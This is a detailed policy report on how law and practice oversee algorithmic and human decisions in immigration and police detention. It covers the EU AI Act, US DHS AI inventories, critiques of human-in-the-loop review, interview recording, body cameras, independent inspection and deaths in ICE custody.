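The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Agencies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

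Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, because in earlier experiments the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law may drop this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are the uses most likely to end in detention. Where the rule does apply, both people may still mistake the same lookalike for the person sought.

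When police search recorded footage for a face, the Act still forbids them to rely on the match alone for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

The original prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). One of them bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would cover a list of predicted burglars drawn up from age and address, but not a score for the chance that a migrant will miss a hearing, unless missing it is a crime.

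The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for policing, migration and justice, partly because technical standards were late. Systems in use before then are generally exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply, but the Act as adopted gave them until August 2030. In the meantime, European police remain subject to an older directive that restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

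The Act's disclosure duties are also weaker for police and border agencies. Users of high-risk systems must normally tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Police can instead follow the older directive, which lets national law delay or limit this disclosure to protect investigations. Suppliers and agencies must register police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

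### Britain's 2025 data act

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, organisations generally could not make significant decisions solely by automated means, with some exceptions. They now generally can, provided they inform the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if asked. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone.

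Police have their own version of these rules, which lets them withhold the safeguards when, for example, providing them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the decision or the reconsideration, so the reviewer may have to look for mistakes without hearing from the person most likely to notice them.

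These safeguards apply only if the original decision lacked "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority makes involvement meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision relied on profiling, and lets ministers define meaningful involvement further in regulations. A Home Office caseworker who accepts a recommendation from IPIC without giving a reason might count as meaningfully involved, and the person affected by the decision would then have none of these safeguards. A separate exemption lets the Home Office withhold information about how it uses personal data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control.

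### Detention in armed conflict

The duty of armies to review detention is much older than software that recommends whom to detain. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows a state to intern foreign civilians during an international conflict only for serious security reasons. On the state's own territory, an internee can have the decision reconsidered as soon as possible by a court or administrative board, which must then review the case at least twice a year. In occupied territory, internees have a right of appeal, with further reviews every six months if possible.

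These duties apply whether an officer or an algorithm first suggested the internment. To reconsider the case, a board would need to know which facts produced the algorithm's score and hear the internee's response to them, rather than only look up the same score again.

Captured fighters have fewer rights to review. The Third Geneva Convention requires a tribunal when there is doubt about whether someone is a prisoner of war, but a state may hold acknowledged prisoners of war until active hostilities end. If officers treated a face match or a name on a list as removing all doubt, they could wrongly decide someone's status without a tribunal.

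The Conventions set out no comparable review procedure for civil wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to fill that gap in 2005 with principles for internment. It says internees should promptly learn the reasons for their detention and be able to challenge it before an independent and impartial body, which should review each case every six months. These principles are guidance, although some restate binding law.

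The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) calls for human control and judgement in decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as whom to detain and for how long. The double black box that Hackett and Comninos describe could obstruct a review board as well as the detainee. Karpinski's account of the board at Abu Ghraib also suggests that formal review does not guarantee release.

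### The White House memorandum

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main federal rules on agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning tools whose output is "a principal basis" for serious decisions. Agencies must test these tools, assess and monitor their impact, train the people who use them, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal.

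Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards. OMB told them to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. Intelligence agencies and pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements, but the agency must publish any waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

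Some categories of use, including many in law enforcement, count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular tool is not. Under the memorandum, a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. A footnote adds that a tool can form part of an important decision without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for that decision. Together, these passages mean that to decide whether a tool is high-impact, an official would have to find out how much reviewers rely on it, not just whether there are reviewers.

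### How Homeland Security classified its tools

Besides the 46 uses it exempted, DHS's January 2026 inventory classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. The department also made exemptions under President Biden. In December 2024, DHS (2024) classed 39 uses as affecting safety or rights and exempted 27 others that its rules presumed to affect them. Exempted uses therefore rose from about 41% to about 47% of exempted and high-impact uses combined, under slightly different definitions, though most of the increase in their number reflects a longer list.

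#### "A person reviews it"

Homeland Security Investigations argues that some of its tools are not high-impact partly because staff review their outputs before acting. DHS makes a similar case for ELITE, the Palantir tool that reads warrants. It says officers check each lead before deciding what to do (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026).

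The inventory describes ELITE as a tool for extracting addresses. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media, which obtained the user guide, that the tool also maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a "confidence score". Agents can reportedly use the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids. An officer who later checks one address would not be reviewing the choice of neighbourhood.

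Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's defence a fallacy. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because it has already influenced them. For example, surveillance towers at the border alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the towers are not high-impact because they only report what they were trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

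The tower example is persuasive about where agents are sent but less so about what they do on arrival, when they can see for themselves whether the tower detected a person or a cow. The general claim goes too far, because if any influence on a reviewer made a tool high-impact, almost every tool would qualify and agencies would have no way to decide which ones need the most attention. Influence also varies widely, from the modest effect of labels in a face-matching experiment to ICE officers' near-total acceptance of advice to detain. DHS could measure how often its reviewers depart from ELITE's output, but its published reasoning relies on the fact that a review takes place.

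A revised DHS directive in September 2026 made the high-impact classification matter more. The 2025 version had required human oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it only for high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. An official can now classify a tool as not high-impact because somebody reviews its output, even though the directive does not require that review for tools classified this way.

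The directive still forbids officers to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches and seizures, so a person has to make the decision. But the chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Bowman said that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule, and objected that a waiver under the directive needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

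#### What happened after the April deadline

DHS published its progress on the safeguards in July, three months after the deadline, and some entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection stopped classing an identity app for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about managing the risks. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, although the reader had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the entries about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress".

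The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, raised the classification of a tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, but DHS marked the required appeal process as "not applicable". Bowman pointed out that a mistake could lead to someone losing the freedom to travel or being detained.

The January inventory said that monitoring of Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, was unfinished. The update came after ICE had been using the app for about a year. It says that sufficient monitoring protocols are now in place, but it gives no results from them and no error rate.

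The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, meaning that DHS had filled in the fields. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes federal entries as typically a single sentence long and lacking the context needed to understand how an agency uses a system. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification, so a detainee's lawyer would not have found them in the public inventory.

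### Green's case against oversight rules

The laws and policies above mostly assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this assumption is wrong and that rules built on it do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

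According to Green, most research shows that people cannot do what these policies ask. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and often override a tool in ways that make decisions worse. Officers in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can persuade people to trust a wrong answer. Green also points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, yet ask the same staff to check the predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

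Green's second objection is that a human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it never does.

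Oversight rules also help leaders avoid blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief and the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had earlier said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

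#### Justify the tool and test the check

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, because better accuracy cannot justify a use that violates basic rights. Green would ban police face recognition on this ground. The agency would then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. Detention requires a great deal of judgement, so under Green's scheme people would make the decision, and they could use a tool only if it was trustworthy and only as far as rigorous research showed that it helped.

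The agency would also have to show that its human check works. Researchers would test the tool first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring the officials' decisions after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

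### Replies to Green

People may oversee algorithms better than Green's review of the research suggests. His own article cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The trial of the Public Safety Assessment and the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that at least some judges did better than a tool. These results weaken Green's claim about what people can do, but they support his demand for testing, because nobody could have known in advance which judges would do well.

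Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles a person can play, such as giving reasons, treating the subject with dignity, slowing a process down or taking responsibility for its outcome. A detainee may reasonably want a hearing from someone who can listen, even if that person predicts no better than the software. But they also warn that a person may be there only to absorb blame, and they urge lawmakers to specify which role the person should play. An officer who approves a flag in a few seconds does not listen to the detainee or give reasons, so these arguments do little to defend that kind of check.

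Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, accepts much of the criticism but would design oversight to address it. Overseers could, for example, decide in groups and serve limited terms, on the assumption that any individual may be careless or biased. These measures would suit a review board better than an agent in the street.

Green's tests would be hard to run for detention because nobody knows what people who stayed in custody would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. Researchers could use old cases in which everyone was released, but those people were probably less risky than the ones officers detain now. Face matching is much easier to test because the researchers know the right answer.

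Public approval may also fail to protect immigration detainees, because most of them cannot vote and an elected body might approve a harsh tool that voters want. Green suggests that federal agencies could instead publish their plans and respond to comments, which would at least let detainees' lawyers object. Without that outside review, written justification offers little protection. DHS officials gave reasons for most of the 46 tools they exempted, but they were judging their own department's software.

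If an agency cannot show that its tool and its reviewers work well together, Green would have people make the decision without the tool. That default protects detainees only if the people are fairer than the tool. ICE's officers usually rejected their tool's recommendations to release someone, so removing the software would probably not have freed many more people.

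## Recording and inspection in places of custody

Legal duties of human review mostly concern the decision to detain someone. Whether or not software helped make that decision, the detainee then spends days or months in a place where staff hold nearly all the power. Governments have tried to prevent abuse there by recording interviews, putting cameras on officers, giving people early access to lawyers and doctors, and sending inspectors. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from police work, with much less from immigration jails.

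### The deterrence condition

All these measures work partly by deterrence. In a simple model that the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, people hold back from misconduct when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that misconduct leads to punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose a detective values a forced confession as much as a week's pay, because it saves him work and pleases his boss, and the penalty is a year's suspension without pay. He should hold back if he thinks the chance of punishment is more than 1 in 52, or about 1.9%.

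A camera leads to punishment only if it is running, someone watches the recording, and the agency then acts on what the viewer saw. Multiplying the three shares gives p (all figures are invented):

| Interviews recorded | Recordings watched | Misconduct acted on once seen | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.13 weeks' pay |
| 100% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 weeks' pay |
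| 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 2.6 weeks' pay |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.26 weeks' pay |

Buying enough cameras to record every interview doubles the expected penalty, but only to about a quarter of what the detective gains. The penalty exceeds the gain once someone watches one recording in ten, but this benefit disappears if the agency ignores most of what the viewers report.

Footage that nobody routinely watches can still be useful when a detainee complains, because the viewer then knows which recording to open. Complaints therefore raise the chance of detecting a problem well above the share of recordings watched, provided detainees can complain safely and the agency has kept the footage.

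The model does not describe a guard who lashes out in anger without weighing the penalties. Officers also act on their own estimate of p, so a new camera may worry them for a few months until they notice that nobody mentions the footage. Guards who believe their superiors want the abuse, as those at Abu Ghraib did, may expect no penalty.

### Recorded interviews

Until the 1980s, detectives in England and Wales usually wrote down a suspect's words, often afterwards, and courts heard many arguments about invented confessions. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which took effect in 1986, replaced this practice with detailed rules. A custody officer who is not involved in the investigation records everything that happens to the suspect. Until police charge the suspect, a second officer must review the detention within six hours and then at least every nine hours. This officer must be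 at least an inspector and not directly involved in the investigation. The suspect can have a free lawyer and have someone told of the arrest. A code of practice under the Act introduced tape recording, which spread to police stations nationwide over the next few years. Officers sealed one copy of each tape in front of the suspect so that nobody could alter it unnoticed.

Irving and McKenzie observed interviews at Brighton police station before and after the Act, and saw far fewer manipulative tactics in 1986 than in 1979. Some tactics had returned by 1987, especially in serious cases. Most stations did not yet have tape recorders in 1986, so the early improvement was probably due more to the Act's other rules. Because the changes were introduced together, nobody can say exactly how much the tapes contributed.

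The tapes let outsiders find out what went on in interview rooms. The researcher John Baldwin studied 600 recorded interviews and found few bullies but many poorly prepared officers who assumed the suspect was guilty and repeated the same questions. In 1992 the police adopted a new national interviewing method, which trains officers to gather information instead of pressing for a confession.

Recording exposed how detectives questioned Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff, but it evidently did not deter them. In December 1988 they questioned him for about 13 hours over five days. He said more than 300 times that he was not involved before he gave in. His solicitor was in the room but hardly intervened. The Court of Appeal judges were horrified when they heard the tape, and quashed the convictions in 1992, after Miller had spent four years in custody. A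 prosecution of former officers over the investigation collapsed in 2011.

#### Does a camera change what interviewers do?

*Does video recording alter the behavior of police during interrogation?* (Kassin et al., 2014) describes an experiment with 61 investigators from a police department in a midsized city. Each investigator inspected a staged crime scene and then questioned a man playing the suspect. Only half the suspects had committed the mock crime. The researchers filmed every session but told only half the investigators, chosen at random, that they were being recorded.

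Investigators who knew about the camera made less use of minimisation, which means playing down the offence so that confessing seems harmless. They also made somewhat less use of maximisation, which includes accusing the suspect and exaggerating the evidence, although that difference was only marginally significant. Suspects did not know which investigators had been told about the camera, but they felt less pressure to confess from those who had.

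Random assignment makes this good evidence that the camera caused the change. But the investigators came from one department, knew the crime was staged, and may have expected the researchers to watch every recording. A detective who expects nobody to watch the recordings has less reason to be careful. The study also measured tactics, not false confessions.

*Does video recording inhibit crime suspects?* (2019) tested whether suspects stop talking if they know about a camera, as some police worry they will. Researchers worked with a small city's police to record 122 real suspects, and a randomly chosen group was told about the camera. Those suspects spoke as much as the others and were as likely to waive their right to silence and to confess.

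#### Where the recording starts and what it shows

The camera's position can make it harder for reviewers to recognize coercion in a recorded interrogation. ABA Journal's *Videotaped confessions may be too persuasive, law prof warns* describes experiments led by the psychologist Daniel Lassiter, in which mock jurors watched recorded interrogations. Those who saw only the suspect were significantly less likely to judge the questioning coercive than those who also saw the interrogator, even when the interrogator made an explicit threat. Judges and police officers showed the same bias. A supervisor could therefore miss coercion even after watching all the footage, if it shows only the suspect.

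Officers can also talk to a suspect in the car or the cell before the recording starts, then film only the confession. Kassin et al. (2025), a scientific review of false confessions, recommends a legal duty to record every suspect interview in full, from a neutral camera angle. It also calls for limits on how long police can question suspects and on presenting them with false evidence, because recording a misleading tactic gives nobody grounds to punish it if the tactic is lawful.

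### Body cameras

Cameras on officers' uniforms extend recording to arrests, transport and cells. In the largest early trial, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) randomly assigned cameras to some of 2,224 police officers in Washington DC. After at least seven months, they found no statistically detectable difference in use of force or complaints from the public between officers with cameras and those without.

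An earlier trial in Rialto, California, had much more encouraging results. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly chose the shifts on which officers wore cameras, and counted about half as many uses of force on those shifts as on the others. But the department had only about 54 patrol officers, and the trial recorded only 25 uses of force, 8 on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without.

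Rules on when to switch the camera on may explain part of the difference. Ariel and colleagues (2016) compared ten trials and found that cameras had no overall effect on the use of force. When officers followed the protocol, which required them to keep the camera on and tell people about it, force was 37% lower than among officers without cameras. When officers chose for themselves when to record, it was 71% higher. The researchers did not randomly assign officers to follow or ignore the protocol, so the groups that followed it may have differed in other ways.

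Activation rules cannot fully explain the result in Washington, where officers were supposed to start recording at the beginning of an encounter. The city's police had already gone through years of use-of-force reform, which may have left less to improve. Officers without cameras also worked alongside colleagues who had them, so both groups could expect to be filmed. Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force, but complaints fell. This could be because officers behave better or because people drop weak allegations once they learn of the footage.

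None of these trials randomly varied how often supervisors watched the footage. Going by the arithmetic above, how often they watch should matter more than the number of cameras. An agency could test this quite cheaply by reviewing some teams' recordings every week, telling those teams about the reviews, and comparing their use of force with that of other teams.

Most of the trials involved patrol officers in public places, where bystanders may also be filming. In a cell, the official camera could provide the only footage, which makes gaps in recording more serious. In early 2026, ICE's own inspectors spent three days at Camp East Montana in El Paso, the country's largest immigration detention centre. They found 49 deficiencies, 22 of which concerned force and restraints, according to ABC News' *Inspectors find dozens of safety violations at largest ICE detention center* (2026). Staff had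 failed to film some incidents, to document some and to arrange medical examinations after physical altercations. When any of these records is missing, an investigator has less evidence to check the others against.

### A lawyer, a doctor and a phone call

Abuse during questioning is most likely in the first hours and days of custody, before anyone outside knows where the person is. Three safeguards are meant to end that isolation. Police notify the family, who can start asking questions. An independent lawyer can sit in on interviews and object to them, and an independent doctor can record injuries while they are fresh. These safeguards make abuse more likely to be detected. A lawyer may also reduce what police gain from abuse, because a court can exclude an improperly obtained confession.

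These safeguards fail if the lawyer stays silent, as Miller's did, or if the doctor examines the detainee with a guard in the room. Police can also delay access until after the important interview. US immigration detainees can hire a lawyer but generally have no right to one at public expense, so many have none.

#### Sixteen countries over thirty years

*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (Carver and Handley, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to measure which safeguards reduce torture. Researchers in 16 countries, including Turkey, Indonesia, Chile and Britain, tracked torture and its prevention from 1984 to 2014. For each year, they rated the frequency, geographic spread and severity of torture and combined the ratings into a single score.

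Carver and Handley also scored each country's preventive measures against international standards, in four groups: detention, prosecution, monitoring and complaints. Each group had one score for the law and another for practice. They then calculated how closely each score was associated with less torture, and used the country histories to interpret the results.

| Measures | Association with less torture |
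|---|---|
| Detention safeguards in practice, such as prompt access to a lawyer and doctor and no unofficial places of detention | Strongest |
| Investigating and prosecuting torturers | Clear, but weaker |
| Independent monitoring of places of detention | Clear, but weaker |
| Complaints bodies | No measurable effect |

Practice mattered much more than law, and the two differed in many of the countries. A constitution can promise access to a lawyer, for example, while police ignore the promise. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which commissioned the research, reports on its page *Does torture prevention work?* that national oversight bodies have since paid more attention to how police apply safeguards during the first hours of custody.

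The study shows only an association, and a government that stops wanting torture may start letting lawyers in at the same time. Following each country for 30 years lets researchers see which change came first, but it doesn't remove this problem. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, objects that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the safeguards affect each other. This matters for the ranking because safeguards may depend on each other. A prosecutor may need a doctor's report to convict anyone, and the report may deter nobody unless a prosecutor might use it. Cutting the safeguard with the weaker association could then make the stronger one less effective.

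Petersen also notes that the torture score excluded ill-treatment that falls short of torture. The score could therefore miss serious problems, such as detention centre staff ignoring requests for a doctor.

#### The Méndez Principles

Carver and Handley's findings contributed to the *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, which experts published in 2021. These are commonly called the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture who called for such a standard in 2016. The six principles cover the scientific, legal and ethical foundations of interviewing, the conduct of the interview, vulnerable people, training, accountability and implementation.

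An interviewer who follows them studies the evidence beforehand, keeps an open mind about guilt, asks open questions and lets the person give a full account before testing it against what is known. Lawyers, medical care and complete records are part of the method, so an officer who questions someone without them is also interviewing badly.

Research gives some support to this approach. Meissner and colleagues (2014) pooled laboratory experiments and found that accusatory questioning produced more true confessions than simply asking, but also more false ones. Methods aimed at gathering information preserved or increased true confessions and reduced false ones. This weakens the claim that police must choose between humane interviews and effective ones, although volunteers in a laboratory have much less to lose than suspects do. The principles are not binding and are unlikely to change an agency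 whose managers reward confessions.

### Visits by independent inspectors

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, provides for visits by an international subcommittee and requires each country that has joined to have its own independent inspection body, known as a national preventive mechanism. Inspectors can choose where to go, see information about how staff treat detainees, and interview people in private. The United States has not joined.

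Inspectors can rarely see abuse as it happens. Two three-day visits a year cover about 1.6% of the time, and one such visit every two years covers 0.4%. Inspectors detect abuse mainly through what remains afterwards, such as injuries, logbooks, recordings and detainees' memories. If staff can wait until the inspectors leave and then punish detainees who talked to them, most of that evidence disappears.

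Advance notice of an inspection lets staff hide some problems. In *Inside ICE’s Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a detainee described fresh paint and better food before an inspection. Homeland Security began requiring members of Congress to give a week's notice of visits to ICE facilities. *ICE Is a Death Machine* (2026), an opinion article in The UnPopulist, reports that a federal judge blocked the rule, the department quietly brought it back in a memo, and the court blocked it again.

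Carver and Handley's results support monitoring in general but provide little evidence about the protocol itself because, as APT points out, only two of the 16 countries had a working national preventive mechanism for even part of the period. APT also reports that many improvements in detention safeguards began as recommendations from monitoring bodies, so Carver and Handley may have attributed some of monitoring's benefit to better detention practice.

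### The 2025 cuts to US detention oversight

On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent layoff notices to nearly all staff at three of its internal oversight offices, according to WOLA (2026), a human rights organisation. Two of these offices dealt with detention. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated alleged abuses across the department, and the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman took complaints from detainees and inspected detention facilities.

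The ombudsman's office closed in May 2026. ABC News' *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down* (2026) reports that the department blamed the closure on Congress, which it said had not funded the office. Opponents argue in court that only Congress can abolish an office it created. The civil rights office still exists, but a former employee said in a court filing that it cannot conduct "meaningful investigations", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Shutters DHS Watchdog Amid Rampant and Growing Detainee Abuse*. The civil rights office is one of three bodies that normally investigate a death in ICE custody, according to OPB's *Immigration detention on track for deadliest fiscal year since 2004* (2026).

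The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists four bodies that had been inspecting immigration detention: two ICE units, the ombudsman, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. With the ombudsman gone, the inspector general is the only one left outside ICE. In 2025, GAO recommended setting goals for inspections and measuring whether those goals were met. Without such measures, nobody can say how well the old system protected detainees.

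#### Fewer inspections and better grades

ICE's own inspectors also became less active. Del Mastro and Clausen (2026) counted 36.25% fewer published inspection reports in 2025 than in 2024. ICE then relaxed its schedule from two inspections a year to one every year or every other year. By late June 2026, 15 of the 45 facilities holding at least 500 people had gone more than 12 months without an inspection, according to CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year*. The number of facilities to inspect also rose from 134 in January 2025 to 272 in July 2026, according to Migration Policy Institute figures cited in MundoNow's *ICE Found Medical Care Failures in 23 of 29 Deaths in Custody* (2026).

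*‘Life-and-death implications’* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, which found that the number of facilities rated "superior" rose as deaths rose. The analysis also found that the number of violations fell by 68% between 2022 and 2025 (CalMatters, 2026). Fewer inspections find fewer violations, so the fall does not show that conditions improved. The layoffs cannot explain all of the fall, because the comparison starts three years before them.

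Facilities rarely failed inspections even before the cuts. Federal spending law bars ICE from keeping a contract with a facility that fails two inspections in a row, and the Project On Government Oversight suggests that this rule may be one reason so few fail. If so, the rule complicates the deterrence condition, because a penalty so drastic that inspectors avoid triggering it is less likely to be imposed.

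#### Deaths in custody

*Dying in Detention* (2026), by Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, counts 52 deaths in ICE custody between 20 January 2025 and 4 June 2026. By November the total was at least 62, according to Truthout's *ICE’s Own Investigations Reveal Deaths in Custody Caused by Medical Neglect*. Fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, had 37 deaths, nearly twice as many as the year before, according to a Bloomberg Law count cited in Garcia's *Fiscal Year 2026 Becomes Deadliest in ICE History* (2026). Kocher's *The First ICE Detention Death of Fiscal 2027* (2026) also calls fiscal 2026 the deadliest year on record.

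Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights found that the death rate in ICE detention rose by about 140% in the year from January 2025. ICE was holding many more people, so some increase in the number of deaths was likely. But 39 detainees died that year, compared with the roughly 16 deaths expected among the same number of people at the previous year's rate.

The later death counts are not fully comparable with earlier ones because on 4 June 2026 ICE stopped reporting deaths that occur within 30 days of release. According to IBTimes UK's *ICE Quietly Kills Rule Tracking Detainee Deaths After Release* (2026), the rule requiring these reports dated from 2021, after ICE released a comatose man, Martin Vargas Arellano, three days before he died and did not report his death to Congress. Official totals may now omit similar deaths.

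ICE's internal reviews give the best evidence of what went wrong. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained 29 of them, covering deaths between January 2025 and January 2026. According to The Rio Times' *US Detention Reviews Fault Care in 23 Deaths* (2026), ICE's investigators found failings in medical care in 23 of the cases, and concluded in only three of those that the failings had not contributed directly to the death. Huabing Xie, a detainee in California, reported chest pain, but neither of the two medical providers responsible for him examined him. He died of a heart attack nearly two hours later.

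None of this shows that closing the oversight offices caused the deaths. Crowding, longer stays, staff shortages and changes to payments for outside medical care happened in the same period, and Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights list lost oversight as one likely cause among several. The mix of people ICE detains may also have changed. A better test would compare death rates at facilities that lost inspections with those at facilities that kept them, though this comparison could also mislead if ICE sends inspectors where it expects trouble.

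The reviews show that detecting failings is not enough on its own. ICE's investigators identified the failings, but the public learned of them through a newspaper's records request. ICE posted a separate batch of mortality reviews on its website on 25 September 2026 and had removed them by 30 September.

### Inspecting the software as well as the cells

An inspector who visits a jail can look at the cells and ask to see the medical log, but if software helps run the jail, some decisions that affect detainees leave no trace in either. In a hypothetical case, a jail uses software to rank requests for medical care, and a man reports chest pain at 2.05 p.m. The software places him eleventh in the queue, and he is dead by the time a nurse reaches him at 3.50. The paper record would show only a request and a late response, so the inspector might conclude that the nurse was slow.

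To find out what happened, the inspector needs the software's log, including the words the man used, the rank he received, when the list appeared on the nurse's screen, and whether she opened his request or moved it on the list. Someone outside the jail should hold a copy, because the people under inspection have a motive to alter the log.

The jail also has to keep the log long enough for inspectors to check it. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If a jail kept entries for only six months, an inspector who came every two years would find none from the first 18 months after the previous visit.

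Inspectors should also be able to see each threshold setting, who changed it and the reason they gave. A manager may have raised the threshold for an urgent alert because staff complained of too many false alarms, and that decision could have put the man eleventh.

A version history lets inspectors reconstruct the system as it was on the day of a decision. ICE used 19 versions of its detention risk tool in about four years, so a test of the current version could reveal little about a decision made two years earlier. With the right version, an inspector could re-enter a request with "chest pain" changed to "pain in chest" and see whether the detainee's rank changes.

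Inspectors cannot learn from logs why the nurse followed the list, so they also need the right to question staff in private. The nurse can say whether she had time to read all eleven requests, and whether anyone had told her that she could see the eleventh patient first. The UN protocol lets national inspectors interview anyone they believe can supply relevant information, which should include the manager who set the threshold and the supplier's engineers. The inspectors' right under the protocol to information about the treatment of detainees should also cover the log, although a supplier may claim that its software is a trade secret.

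## Testing reviewers and auditing their decisions

An inspector can learn from a log that an official opened a file for 40 seconds and then approved the detention, but not whether the approval was right. Override rates don't show that either. To find out whether human review works, an agency has to give reviewers some cases whose answers it already knows, or have someone else decide the same cases without knowing the first result.

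Airports, laboratories and hospitals have tested their reviewers and audited their decisions for years. Detention agencies mostly have not, so nearly all the evidence comes from other fields.

### Why reviewers miss rare mistakes

When an AI system is usually right, wrong flags are rare, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

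Rarity seems to affect people's decisions more than their perception. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. The pooled estimate of this effect may be too large, because smaller studies reported bigger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare.

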